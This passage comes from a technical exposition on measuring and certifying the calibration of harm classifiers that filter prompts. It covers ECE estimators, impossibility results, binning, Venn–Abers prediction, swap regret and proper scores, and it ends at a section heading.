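One can estimate the noise and subtract it. Meteorologists had worked out such a correction by 2012, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for classifiers that return a limited number of different scores. It applies to the squared calibration error. For each score s, with n_s prompts and an observed harmful share ȳ_s, the corrected squared gap is

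(s − ȳ_s)² − ȳ_s(1 − ȳ_s) / (n_s − 1).

In the example with 100 prompts per bin, if each bin has a single score, noise alone makes the squared gap 0.0025 on average. The subtracted term also averages 0.0025, so the corrected estimate for a calibrated classifier averages zero, though it can be negative in a particular sample. For B different scores, the uncorrected estimate needs a number of labels roughly proportional to B, while the corrected one needs a number proportional to √B. The correction doesn't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

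Roelofs and colleagues instead start with few equal-mass bins and add more for as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from each bin to the next, reasoning that any dip is probably noise. In their tests, this worked better than the subtraction for miscalibrated models and worse for calibrated ones. They also tested how well the estimates identified the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard binned ECE led to the right choice for three classifiers, compared with seven for the new estimate.

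*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. The ECE equals the average of w(S) × (Y − S), where w is +1 at scores that understate harm and −1 at scores that overstate it. The method uses one part of the data to guess these signs and the other to compute the average. A wrong guess can only lower the expected result, so noise no longer makes a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated on average. But an estimate near zero may come from a calibrated classifier or from poor guesses.

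Another approach keeps the binned ECE and compares it with the noise floor. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark for models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers without generating text. It keeps the model's confidence in each answer but randomly redraws whether the answer counts as right, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.8 is right with probability 0.8. The simulated results are therefore calibrated by construction. The benchmark repeats this 200 times, averages the binned ECE to get the null ECE, and reports the ratio of the real ECE to the null ECE. For a calibrated model, this ratio is 1 on average and can reach about 1.5 by chance.

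With 500 test items, the null ECE, which is the ECE that sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model, ranged from 0.002 for questions that a model answered with near certainty to 0.049 for questions on which it spread its probability widely. A raw ECE of 0.04 would be twenty times the null ECE for the first kind of question but below it for the second.

A high ratio is evidence of miscalibration, but it doesn't measure how large or dangerous the miscalibration is. When deciding whether to block a message, the commercial model Jev and the open model Kev-9B were right on all 300 items, yet their ratios were 3.0 and 2.9. These models were only underconfident, since any confidence below 100% counts as miscalibration when every answer is right. When assigning priorities to support tickets, a version of the open model Laya had a ratio of only 1.3, within the range of chance, but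 it was right just 38% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 34% of the time. For a fixed amount of miscalibration, the ratio also grows with the sample size, because the noise floor falls while the real error stays the same.

### Why no sample can confirm a low ECE

Better estimators can't solve the problem completely. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we collect a billion labelled prompts that all have different scores. A second source of traffic then draws its prompts at random from this fixed pool. Each score in the pool belongs to a single prompt, which is either harmful or harmless, so the true frequency of harmful prompts at each score is 1 or 0. The same classifier has an ECE of about one third on this second source.

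An operator who draws 1,000 prompts from the pool will almost never draw the same one twice. The sample therefore looks just like 1,000 prompts from the original source, where the ECE is zero, and the operator cannot tell from any calculation on it whether the prompts came from the pool or the original source.

The pool is artificial, since nobody expects harm to depend on the ninth decimal place of a score. If the frequency of harm changes smoothly with the score, one can estimate the ECE. But a guarantee that relies on smoothness is not distribution-free, and Kumar and colleagues point out that one can't verify such an assumption in practice. The pool leaves the error rate of any given threshold almost unchanged. For example, the false omission rate at 0.05 is a single frequency over all allowed prompts, and it is about 2.5% in both cases. But the ECE requires the frequency of harm at each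 separate score, which the sample can't determine.

Gupta and colleagues used the same device to prove a set of theorems. They connect three kinds of statement, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Approximate calibration:** the score is within ε of the true frequency of harm at that score.
- **Confidence interval:** an interval computed from the score contains that frequency.
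- **Prediction set:** a set of labels computed from the score, such as {0} or {0, 1}, contains the prompt's actual label.

Calibration and confidence intervals are nearly interchangeable. If a score is within ε of the frequency, the score plus or minus ε is a confidence interval. Conversely, if every score has a confidence interval, the midpoints of those intervals are approximately calibrated scores, with ε equal to half the width of the widest interval.

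If a procedure produces confidence intervals that are valid for every distribution, those intervals must also be prediction sets, provided no single score has a positive probability of occurring. The intervals must be valid for the pool, where the frequency at each score is the label itself, so they must contain the label there. Samples from a very large pool are indistinguishable from samples of the original traffic, so the intervals must also contain the label for the original traffic.

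Such intervals are nearly useless. If half the prompts at every score are harmful, the interval must contain both the frequency, 0.5, and the label, which is 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When it contains both, it is at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least 0.5 − δ, or 0.4 if δ is 10%, however many labels the operator collects. Prediction sets don't have this problem, and split conformal prediction produces informative ones for any classifier that separates the labels well.

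### What this means for recalibration

The most common recalibration methods fit a simple curve to labelled data. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the labels on the scores. For classifiers that already return probabilities, it usually multiplies the log-odds of the score by one constant and adds another. Temperature scaling uses only the multiplier. Beta scaling uses three constants, which lets the curve bend differently at the two ends of the range. These methods need little data because they fit so few constants.

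All three curves are strictly increasing, so two prompts with different scores before recalibration still have different scores afterwards. Gupta and colleagues proved that no such one-to-one method can be calibrated for every distribution, even with unlimited data:

1. A one-to-one curve doesn't change which prompts share a score, so the frequency of harm at a new score is the same as at the old score it came from.
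2. If the new score were always within ε of this frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ, then the new score plus or minus ε would be a valid confidence interval for every distribution.
3. For some distributions, the average width of such intervals is at least 0.5 − δ, so 2ε must be at least 0.5 − δ.

With δ at 10%, Platt scaling by itself can't guarantee an ε below 0.2. This is a worst case, and the usual error may be smaller than 20 percentage points.

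In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) extended the result to finite samples and to every possible procedure, including those that train a model from scratch. Suppose a procedure uses n labelled examples and guarantees, for every distribution, an ECE of at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. If c and δ are small and the outcomes are truly uncertain, then with high probability its scores are mostly piecewise constant, taking at most n² different values on most inputs.

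The limit is high, since 1,000 examples allow a million distinct values. But a smooth curve applied to continuously varying scores takes infinitely many values, so it can't have such a guarantee.

The theorem also implies that no test can reliably confirm a low ECE for classifiers with continuous scores. If such a test existed, an operator could train any classifier on half the data, test its ECE on the other half, and replace it with a constant score equal to the overall frequency of the outcome if the classifier failed. This procedure would guarantee a low ECE while often returning a classifier with continuous scores, which the theorem shows is impossible. The same paper proposes cutoff calibration error, which measures calibration over ranges of scores and can be estimated from a sample.

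Platt scaling also has a simpler weakness. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which the original scores take only the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The outcome frequencies at these scores don't lie on a logistic curve, so Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with infinite data. An operator could easily measure the frequency at each score, detect the error and correct it with a more flexible method. If the scores were continuous, the operator might not be able to detect the error at all.

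### Histogram binning

Histogram binning produces the kind of step function that the theorems require. It sorts held-out prompts into bins by their original scores and replaces every score in a bin with the share of harmful prompts observed there. A classifier with ten bins then has at most ten different scores, and the frequency of harmful prompts at each score can be estimated by counting.

Gupta and colleagues bound the error of this count. Let p̂ be the observed harmful share in a bin, N the number of held-out prompts in it, and B the number of bins. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate of harm in every bin is within

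√( 2 p̂(1 − p̂) ln(3B/δ) / N ) + 3 ln(3B/δ) / N

of the observed share. For ten bins and a δ of 10%, ln(3B/δ) is ln 300, or about 5.7. If a bin holds 1,000 prompts and 5% of them are harmful, the first term is 0.023 and the second 0.017, so the margin is about 4 percentage points. The table gives the margin, in percentage points, for other cases with ten bins.

| Prompts in the bin | None harmful | 5% harmful | 50% harmful |
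|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 34.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The bin's new score of 0.05 is approximately calibrated, because the true rate is within 4 points of it. The bin can also provide a high-probability guarantee on a threshold. If it is the lowest bin and the operator allows exactly the prompts in it, the false omission rate is at most about 9%, with probability at least 90% over the held-out sample. This guarantee holds however poor the original scores were.

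The bound covers all ten bins at once, so the operator can look at the results before deciding how many of the lowest bins to allow. The false omission rate is a weighted average of the rates in those bins, so it can't exceed the highest of their upper limits.

A bin with a score of 0.05 doesn't meet a 5% budget under this bound, though. To certify 5% for a single bin, the operator could find at most 18 harmful prompts among the 1,000. The bound is this strict partly because its simple formula is loose for rare events. If none of the 1,000 prompts is harmful, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.7%. A direct calculation that allows each of the ten bins a 1% chance of failure gives a limit below 0.5%, because if the true rate were 0.5% or higher, the chance of finding no harmful prompts in 1,000 would be less than 1%.

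The proof assumes that the operator fixes the bins without looking at the data that fill them. Equal-width bins satisfy this, but some may be almost empty, and the table shows that even 100 prompts establish little. For equal-mass bins, Gupta and colleagues use a small separate sample to place the edges. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) later showed on credit default records that splitting the sample noticeably hurts performance, and proved guarantees for using the same data to place the edges and fill the bins.

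Binning also discards information. All prompts in a bin get the same score, so the classifier can no longer rank them against each other, and the grouping loss described in the previous section rises. Using more bins preserves more of the ranking but leaves fewer labels in each bin.

Kumar and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off with scaling-binning. The method fits a smooth curve, as Platt scaling does, divides the fitted values into equal-mass bins, and gives each bin the average of its fitted values instead of the average of its labels. The first average is much less noisy because the fitted values in a bin lie close together, whereas the labels are all 0 or 1. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε², while scaling-binning needs roughly B + 1/ε². On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, scaling-binning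 had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning with 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class.

Gupta and colleagues object that scaling-binning is guaranteed only to be almost as well calibrated as the best curve in the chosen family, which may itself be poorly calibrated. They recommend some form of binning as the last step of any recalibration, with the error bound computed from labels in the bins. The two positions are compatible in practice, because an operator can use scaling-binning to produce the scores and then count labels in a fresh sample to check them. This check is possible because scaling-binning produces a finite number of different scores.

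### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction, which Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced, doesn't need a fixed number of bins. It gives two probabilities for each new prompt instead of one. It builds on isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing staircase to the labels and so chooses its own bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Add the new prompt to the held-out sample with the label 0, fit the staircase, and read off its value p₀ at the new prompt's score.
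2. Do the same with the label 1 to obtain p₁.
3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁.

The guarantee is that the probability matching the true label, p₁ if the prompt is harmful and p₀ otherwise, is perfectly calibrated. To see why, suppose the operator had added the new prompt with its true label. The staircase sorts all the prompts into groups and assigns each group the average of its labels. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to be any member of the combined sample, so if it lands in a group with the value 0.05, its chance of being harmful is exactly 5%.

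This validity is unusual because choosing the calibrated probability requires the label the operator is trying to predict. Gupta and colleagues therefore regard it mainly as theoretical guidance. They also warn against reading the interval as a confidence interval for the true rate. Suppose all 1,000 held-out prompts have the same score as the new one, and 50 of them are harmful. Then p₀ is 50/1,001 and p₁ is 51/1,001, so the interval runs from 5.0% to 5.1%. But the observed share has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and the histogram bound for a single bin gives a margin of 2.8 points at a δ of 10%. The interval measures how much one more label could change the estimate, which is far less than the estimate's likely distance from the true rate.

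The interval narrows as the held-out sample grows, and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that it eventually shrinks to a single calibrated value. For smaller samples, *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) describes faster versions of the method and ways to merge the two probabilities into one, but the exact guarantee applies only to the pair. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the approach from yes-or-no labels to unbounded numerical outcomes.

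A filter can still use the pair safely by acting on the higher probability. Suppose it allows a prompt only if p₁ is below τ. For harmful prompts, p₁ is the calibrated member of the pair, and from this it follows that

P(Y = 1 | p₁ < τ) ≤ τ × P(p₀ < τ) / P(p₁ < τ).

If p₁ is below 0.05 for 80% of prompts and p₀ is below 0.05 for 82%, the false omission rate is at most about 5.1%. This guarantee is only marginal, so the rate for one operator may be higher.

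## Calibration error as a measure of loss from decisions

A gap between scores and frequencies harms an operator only if it leads to worse decisions. Measuring that harm requires assigning a loss to each kind of mistake. Rossellini and colleagues use a two-action loss, which is 1 − τ for allowing a harmful prompt, τ for blocking a harmless one, and 0 for a correct decision. With τ = 0.05, the loss from allowing a harmful prompt is 19 times the loss from blocking a harmless one.

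The cost parameter τ is also the best threshold. If a fraction m of the prompts with a given score are harmful, the average loss per prompt is (1 − τ)m from allowing them and τ(1 − m) from blocking them. Blocking has the lower loss when m exceeds τ. This threshold comes from the ratio of the losses for the two kinds of error, not from a limit on an error rate. In an everyday example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so one should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

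### Swap regret

The operator sees the score s but not m(s), the true frequency of harm at that score. Acting on s does no damage as long as s and m(s) lie on the same side of τ. If s is below τ and m(s) is above it, the filter allows prompts that it should block, and the extra cost per prompt is

(1 − τ)m(s) − τ(1 − m(s)) = m(s) − τ.

In the opposite case, the extra loss is τ − m(s). The swap regret is the average extra loss over all prompts, which the operator could have avoided by reinterpreting the same scores in the best possible way.

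When τ lies between the score and the true frequency, the frequency is at least as far from the score as from τ. Averaging over all prompts shows that the swap regret never exceeds the ECE, whatever the ratio of losses, as Rossellini and colleagues prove.

The bound can be loose. The two-score filter has an ECE of 0.12, because 2.5% of the prompts scoring 0.1 and 40% of those scoring 0.7 are harmful. At τ = 0.2 it makes the best decisions its scores allow, so the regret is zero. At τ = 0.1 it blocks the 80% of prompts that score 0.1, and the regret is 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06. At τ = 0.7 the regret is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. No threshold gives a higher regret, because no threshold lies between the score and the true frequency for both groups of prompts. Classifiers A and B, which both have an ECE of 0.02, have swap regrets of 0.017 and zero at τ = 0.05.

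Swap regret is a term from game theory, where it compares actions instead of scores. For a filter, this means checking whether it would have been better to block everything that the filter allowed. Hu and Wu (2024) point out in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that reinterpreting each score separately is a stricter comparison. Suppose a tenth of the allowed prompts have a score at which 22% are harmful, and the rest are harmless. At τ = 0.05, blocking all the allowed prompts would raise the loss, since only 2.2% of them are harmful, but blocking just that tenth would lower it. The ECE also bounds this stricter form of regret. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a classifier is exactly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on its scores has any swap regret, whatever their decision problem.

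### No regret, high loss

Swap regret compares a filter's decisions only with other decisions based on the same scores, so it can be zero even when the filter is useless. In an earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and two calibrated classifiers both have zero swap regret. The first gives every prompt a score of 0.01, so at τ = 0.05 it lets through all 1,000 harmful prompts, for a total loss of 950. The second gives scores of 0.001 and 0.901. At the same threshold it lets through 99 harmful prompts and blocks 99 harmless ones, for a total loss of 99.

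Conversely, changing the second classifier's scores to 0.01 and 0.5 would make it miscalibrated, with an ECE of about 0.013. But it would make the same decisions at this threshold, so its loss would still be 99.

Allowing every prompt gives a loss of 0.0095 per prompt on this traffic, so an ECE of 0.01 gives the operator a weaker guarantee than switching the filter off would. More generally, blocking every prompt regardless of score gives a loss of at most τ per prompt. At τ = 0.05, a regret bound above 0.05 is therefore no reason to rely on the scores, and many of the bounds below exceed this.

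### Distance from calibration

Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a measure of calibration error should have. It should preserve the guarantees for decisions, be possible to estimate from a modest sample, change little when the scores change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no labels. In 2025 they knew of no measure with all four, and they credited the ECE with only the first.

Błasiok and colleagues designed the distance from calibration to have the second and third properties. It is the average amount the scores would have to change to match those of the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. It is never larger than the ECE, and its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n labelled examples, whatever the distribution.

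But a small distance doesn't protect a decision with a sharp threshold. Rossellini and colleagues show this with an example, which here takes the form of a filter:

1. Three quarters of all prompts are harmful, and the classifier gives every prompt a score of 0.75. It is perfectly calibrated.
2. A tiny error lowers the score of every harmful prompt to 0.749 and raises the score of every harmless one to 0.751. Each score has moved by 0.001, so the distance from calibration is at most 0.001.
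3. With τ = 0.75, the filter now allows every harmful prompt and blocks every harmless one. The loss is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/8.
4. The new scores separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly. An operator who knew this could allow the prompts that score 0.751, block the others and lose nothing, so the swap regret is 3/8 as well.

Half of this regret is a real increase in loss over the 3/16 that the filter lost before the error, when it blocked everything. The other half arises because the altered scores contain information that the constant score lacked, which lowers the best achievable loss from 3/16 to zero. The error also raises the ECE from zero to 0.376.

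The example is extreme, but Rossellini and colleagues saw the same weakness in a simulation. In each of 100 runs, they fitted a logistic regression to 500 examples whose true frequencies followed a more or less curved line, and measured the regret at τ = 0.35. Low ECE went with low regret. The distance from calibration was only noisily related to regret, and at times almost unrelated to it.

### Calibration decision loss

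Hu and Wu approach the problem from the side of the decision maker. Their calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest gain in average payoff that perfect recalibration could bring, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The problems may have any number of actions. A hospital, for example, might release a scan, send it to one radiologist or send it to two. They prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

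The factor of 2 arises partly because the two losses are scaled differently. A wrong choice loses one point in Hu and Wu's umbrella problem and half a point under the two-action loss at τ = 0.5.

The CDL is often far below the ECE because errors affect a decision problem only near its thresholds. In a numerical version of one of Hu and Wu's examples, 10,000 predictions are spread evenly over 100 values, and the true frequency at each value differs from the prediction by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. With a decision threshold of 0.5, only predictions within 0.1 of the threshold can be on the wrong side, and for most of those the true frequency is less than 0.1 past it. The two-action regret is therefore at most 0.01.

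This gap helps forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast. Hu and Wu cite a proof that no method can guarantee an ECE that falls faster than T^(−0.472) over T days. They give a method whose CDL falls in proportion to (log T)/√T, so the regret of every decision maker falls at least that fast. The gap does not help an operator who has to judge a fixed classifier from a sample. The CDL is at least the square of the ECE, so confirming a low CDL would also confirm a low ECE, and no sample can confirm a low ECE when scores are continuous.

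### Why complete protection is not testable

Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure actionable if a small value guarantees low regret, and testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate it. The ECE and the CDL are actionable but not testable, and the distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that no measure can be both for people who act directly on the exact score:

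1. Take a calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The decision maker has to name a number and loses the squared distance between it and the label, 0 or 1. Someone who trusts the classifier names the score.
2. Draw a sample and treat it as a population in its own right. All its scores differ, so one could reinterpret each score as the label that happened to come with it, and lose nothing. Naming the score loses at least 1/9 every time, because every score is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1. The regret on this population is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample.
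3. An actionable measure must be at least 1/9 on this population. A testable measure must approach zero on it as the sample grows, because the sample came from a calibrated source.

The conflict disappears if the regret counts only some reinterpretations of the scores, or if the decision maker responds to something coarser than the exact score.

### Counting only monotone reinterpretations

Rossellini and colleagues take the first route. They consider it unrealistic to compare a decision with every possible reinterpretation, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Their cutoff calibration error looks at ranges of scores instead of single scores:

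cutoff calibration error = the largest value of | E[(Y − S) × 1{S ∈ I}] | over all intervals I,

where 1{S ∈ I} is 1 if the score lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise. For each range of scores, one subtracts the number of harmful prompts that the scores predict from the actual number, and divides by the total number of prompts. In the earlier three-bin example, the upper two bins together had 25 fewer harmful prompts than expected among 1,000 prompts, so the cutoff error of that sample is at least 0.025.

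The scores below τ also form a range, so the false omission rate is at most the mean score of the allowed prompts plus the ratio of the cutoff error to the share of prompts allowed. This bound has the same form as the one based on the ECE and is at least as tight, because the cutoff error never exceeds the ECE.

A small cutoff error also limits the regret against monotone reinterpretations, which either preserve or reverse the order of the scores. For a filter, these are all the other thresholds and the rules that block low scores and allow high ones. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the regret against the best of these is at most twice the cutoff error. In the example with scores of 0.749 and 0.751, the cutoff error is 0.188, so the bound is just above the regret of 0.375.

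The cutoff error is testable because intervals are simple sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value computed from n independent labelled examples is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value, for every distribution. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.1, this margin is about 0.22. Even an estimate of zero would then show only that the regret is below about 0.44, which is far too loose to certify a small budget. A margin of 0.01 would take almost five million labels. The constant 20 reflects a worst-case proof, and actual estimates vary much less. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues with 1,000 examples, their standard deviation was at most 0.016. But a distribution-free guarantee has to use the constant that someone has proved.

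Rossellini and colleagues show that testing a classifier, and replacing its scores with a constant if it fails, guarantees a low cutoff error but can't guarantee a low ECE. However, with 10,000 labels for the test and a target of 0.05, an operator would always get the constant, because the test's margin alone is over four times the target.

### Isotonic regression and richer families

Isotonic regression, the step-function fit used in Venn–Abers prediction, can also recalibrate scores on its own. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the held-out examples by score and starts with each label as its own group. It merges neighboring groups whenever the first has a higher average than the second, until the averages no longer decrease. Each example's new score is the average of its group. If six prompts in order of score have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second, third and fourth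 merge, and the new scores are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

For every distribution, the cutoff error after isotonic regression on n labels is at most (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.35, so the result is useful mainly because the bound shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Ordinary Platt scaling has no such guarantee, but Rossellini and colleagues propose a modified version that has one.

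*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer isotonic regression. With enough data, the single step function it fits does about as well as the best increasing remapping of the scores, however missed harmful prompts are weighted against false alarms. An operator can therefore recalibrate the scores before anyone has decided on that weighting, or for several customers who weigh the two mistakes differently.

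The same paper determines how far one can widen the family of reinterpretations before the regret becomes untestable. Every reinterpretation, combined with a threshold, divides the scores into those to block and those to allow. The limit depends on the VC dimension d of these divisions, which is the largest number of scores that the family can divide in every possible way. A sample of roughly d/ε² examples is enough to estimate the worst regret to within ε, and no method can work with fewer than about √d examples.

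For increasing reinterpretations, d is 1 because a threshold can't block a lower score while allowing a higher one. A much richer family can still be testable. Gopalan and colleagues allow functions that rise and fall, as long as the scores blocked at any threshold form at most r separate intervals. This covers a classifier whose scores understate harm in one or two places in the middle of the range.

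Restricting reinterpretations of the score to gently sloping functions makes the distance from calibration testable, but it does not make the regret testable when decisions depend on a sharp threshold. A function can cross the threshold repeatedly by tiny amounts without ever being steep, so the family of such functions can divide any finite set of scores in any way. The thresholded family therefore has infinite VC dimension, and no finite sample can estimate the regret. If the loss also changes gradually with the score, the regret becomes testable again.

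### Acting on rounded scores

Bairaktari and colleagues keep every reinterpretation in the comparison and change how the decision maker responds to the score. The decision maker rounds the score to a multiple of 1/m, randomly up or down so that its average is unchanged, and then treats the rounded score as a probability. Many prompts share each rounded score, so a sample can show how often those prompts are harmful.

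With m = 16, for example, a score of 0.05 lies between 0 and 0.0625, and the rule rounds it up with a probability of 80%. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore block 80% of the prompts with that score. It would also block 16% of the prompts with a score of 0.01, so coarse rounding is a serious problem when the threshold is close to zero.

The matching measure is the soft-binned calibration decision loss, or SCDL. To calculate it, one rounds the scores to a grid, which is finer for larger m, and finds how often harm occurs at each rounded score. One then computes roughly how much the worst-placed threshold would lose, ignoring errors that rounding alone could cause. A finer grid reveals more miscalibration but makes this loss harder to estimate. One therefore repeats the calculation for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time taking the larger of the loss and 1/m. The SCDL is the smallest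 of these values.

If the SCDL is at most c, a decision maker who rounds predictions to the matching grid has swap regret of at most 4c in every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. The error in estimating the SCDL from n samples shrinks as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no rate faster than 1/√n is possible. The best earlier measure with this kind of guarantee was a binned ECE with about n^(1/3) bins, whose estimation error shrinks only as n^(−1/3).

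The guarantee is still weak for a filter. At τ = 0.05, blocking everything gives a loss of at most 0.05, so the bound of 4c is of little use unless the SCDL is below about 0.0125. The theorem on estimation error also leaves its constants unspecified, so an operator can't use it to work out how many labels are needed to show that the SCDL is that low.

Bairaktari and colleagues extended the simulation by Rossellini and colleagues to compare the measures. In most settings the SCDL had the smallest standard deviation over samples of 1,000. When the true frequencies were an even mix of a straight line and a parabola, the SCDL averaged 0.036 (standard deviation 0.006), the cutoff error 0.068 (0.016) and the binned ECE 0.117 (0.015). But the measures have different scales, so comparing their standard deviations directly makes the SCDL's advantage look clearer than it is. Relative to its average,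 the SCDL varied by 17% in this setting and the binned ECE by 13%.

The results for regret were clearer. For the original classifier, both the cutoff error and the SCDL rose and fell with the swap regret at a threshold of 0.35. The researchers then replaced every score s with 1 − s. The cutoff error still bounded the regret but no longer tracked it. They attribute this to the best reinterpretation of the reversed scores not being monotone. The SCDL correlated moderately with the regret, even though the simulated decision maker acted on exact scores, for which the SCDL's guarantee doesn't hold. The binned ECE had a high correlation. Reversed scores would be an obvious fault in a deployed filter, so the test provides little evidence about the more usual case of scores that are in roughly the right order.

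### Comparing neighbours

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, by Chatterjee and Barber (2026), proposes a measure that is closer to the ECE and uses no bins. If two prompts drawn at random had the same score S and labels Y and Y′, the product (Y − S)(Y′ − S) would equal the squared calibration gap on average, because the chance errors in the two labels are independent and cancel out. Two prompts rarely have exactly the same score, so the method sorts the sample by score, multiplies the errors of neighbours, and averages the products to estimate the measure, called rankECE.

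If two neighbours score 0.030 and 0.031, the product is 0.94 when both are harmful, about −0.03 when only one is, and 0.0009 when neither is. For a calibrated classifier, the positive and negative products cancel on average, so noise doesn't push the estimate up as it does with the binned ECE.

The rankECE never exceeds the squared version of the ECE, and it is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from n labels is within √(81 ln(2/δ)/(32n)) of the true value. For 10,000 labels and δ = 0.1, this margin is about 0.028. Because the rankECE is on a squared scale, this margin is not directly comparable to the 0.22 for the cutoff error. A rankECE of 0.028 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.17 between score and frequency, more than three times a budget of 5%.

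The impossibility results also apply to this method. The rankECE is close to the squared ECE only if the gap between frequency and score doesn't fluctuate too often as the score increases. Chatterjee and Barber construct gaps that fluctuate faster and faster, for which the rankECE is almost zero while the ECE is not. They consider such cases pathological, which is probably right for ordinary classifiers. A high estimate is therefore evidence of miscalibration under any distribution, but a low estimate is evidence of calibration only if the operator assumes that the gap doesn't fluctuate too often.

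| Measure | What a small value guarantees | Estimation error with n labels |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and CDL | Low regret against every reinterpretation | Need not shrink |
| Distance from calibration | Nothing for a sharp threshold | About 1/√n |
| Cutoff calibration error | Low regret against monotone reinterpretations | About 1/√n |
| Binned ECE, n^(1/3) bins | Low regret against every reinterpretation, for those who act on rounded scores | About n^(−1/3) |
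| SCDL | The same as for the binned ECE | About 1/√n, with a logarithmic factor |
| rankECE | Low regret against every reinterpretation, if the gap varies smoothly | About 1/√n |

### Proper scores instead of calibration error

None of these measures shows how well the scores separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished classifier. Researchers who report an ECE usually add accuracy or AUC to cover this separation, but then have no way to choose between a classifier with the lower ECE and one with the lower error rate. Ferrer and Ramos recommend a proper score such as the Brier score, which measures both calibration and separation in one number.

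Their argument rests on the link between proper scores and decisions. One can build a proper score from any decision problem by letting someone make the best decision according to the classifier's probabilities and recording what it costs. The Brier score combines many such problems. For a single prompt,

(S − Y)² = 2 × the average of the two-action loss over all τ between 0 and 1.

If a harmless prompt has a score of 0.3, the filter blocks it at every threshold τ up to 0.3, with a loss of τ, and allows it at higher thresholds, with no loss. The average loss over thresholds from 0 to 1 is 0.045, and twice that is 0.09, the squared error of the score. The Brier score is the mean of these squared errors, so a lower Brier score means a lower average loss for an operator whose cost ratio is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

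To make the number easier to interpret, Ferrer and Ramos divide it by the score of the best constant prediction. A classifier with a result above 1 does worse than that constant prediction, which ignores the input. On traffic with 1% harmful prompts, a constant prediction of 0.01 gets 1, and the calibrated classifier that outputs 0.001 or 0.901 gets 0.19.

Proper scores also avoid the problem of testability. The Brier score is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so by a standard inequality 10,000 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 0.012 with 90% probability, for any distribution and without bins. The same guarantee is not available for its separate calibration and refinement parts. Ferrer and Ramos estimate the calibration part by recalibrating the classifier and measuring how much the score improves. They use this estimate only to decide whether the developer should keep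 the recalibration, which they recommend if the improvement is noticeable. If nobody can change the classifier, they see no practical reason to report its calibration.

But the average loss over all thresholds can be small even when the loss at the threshold in use is large. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and two perfectly calibrated classifiers score them as follows.

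| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring prompts | 900 with a score of 0.03 | 700 with a score of 0.01 |
| High-scoring prompts | 100 with a score of 0.73 | 300 with a score of 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| Harmful prompts allowed at τ = 0.05 | 27 | 7 |
| Harmless prompts blocked at τ = 0.05 | 27 | 207 |
| Total two-action loss at τ = 0.05 | 27 | 17 |

C has a clearly better Brier score than D because it is much better at picking out prompts that are very likely to be harmful. At a threshold of 0.05, though, C allows almost four times as many harmful prompts as D, and its loss is more than 50% higher. C also has the better logarithmic score, 0.18 compared with 0.22, and that score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Every calibration measure in this section is zero for both C and D.

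Ferrer and Ramos acknowledge that judging probabilities in general differs from judging them at a single operating point. The two-action loss at τ = 0.05 is a proper score, but not a strict one, since it can't distinguish classifiers that lead to the same decisions. It ranks C and D correctly, and an operator can estimate it as an average over labelled prompts. However, it requires a ratio between the losses from the two kinds of error. An operator may instead have a limit, such as a policy that at most 2% of allowed prompts may be harmful. Under that limit, D is acceptable at this threshold, with a false omission rate of 1%, but C is not, with a rate of 3%.

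## How a threshold can be certified for any score, calibrated or not

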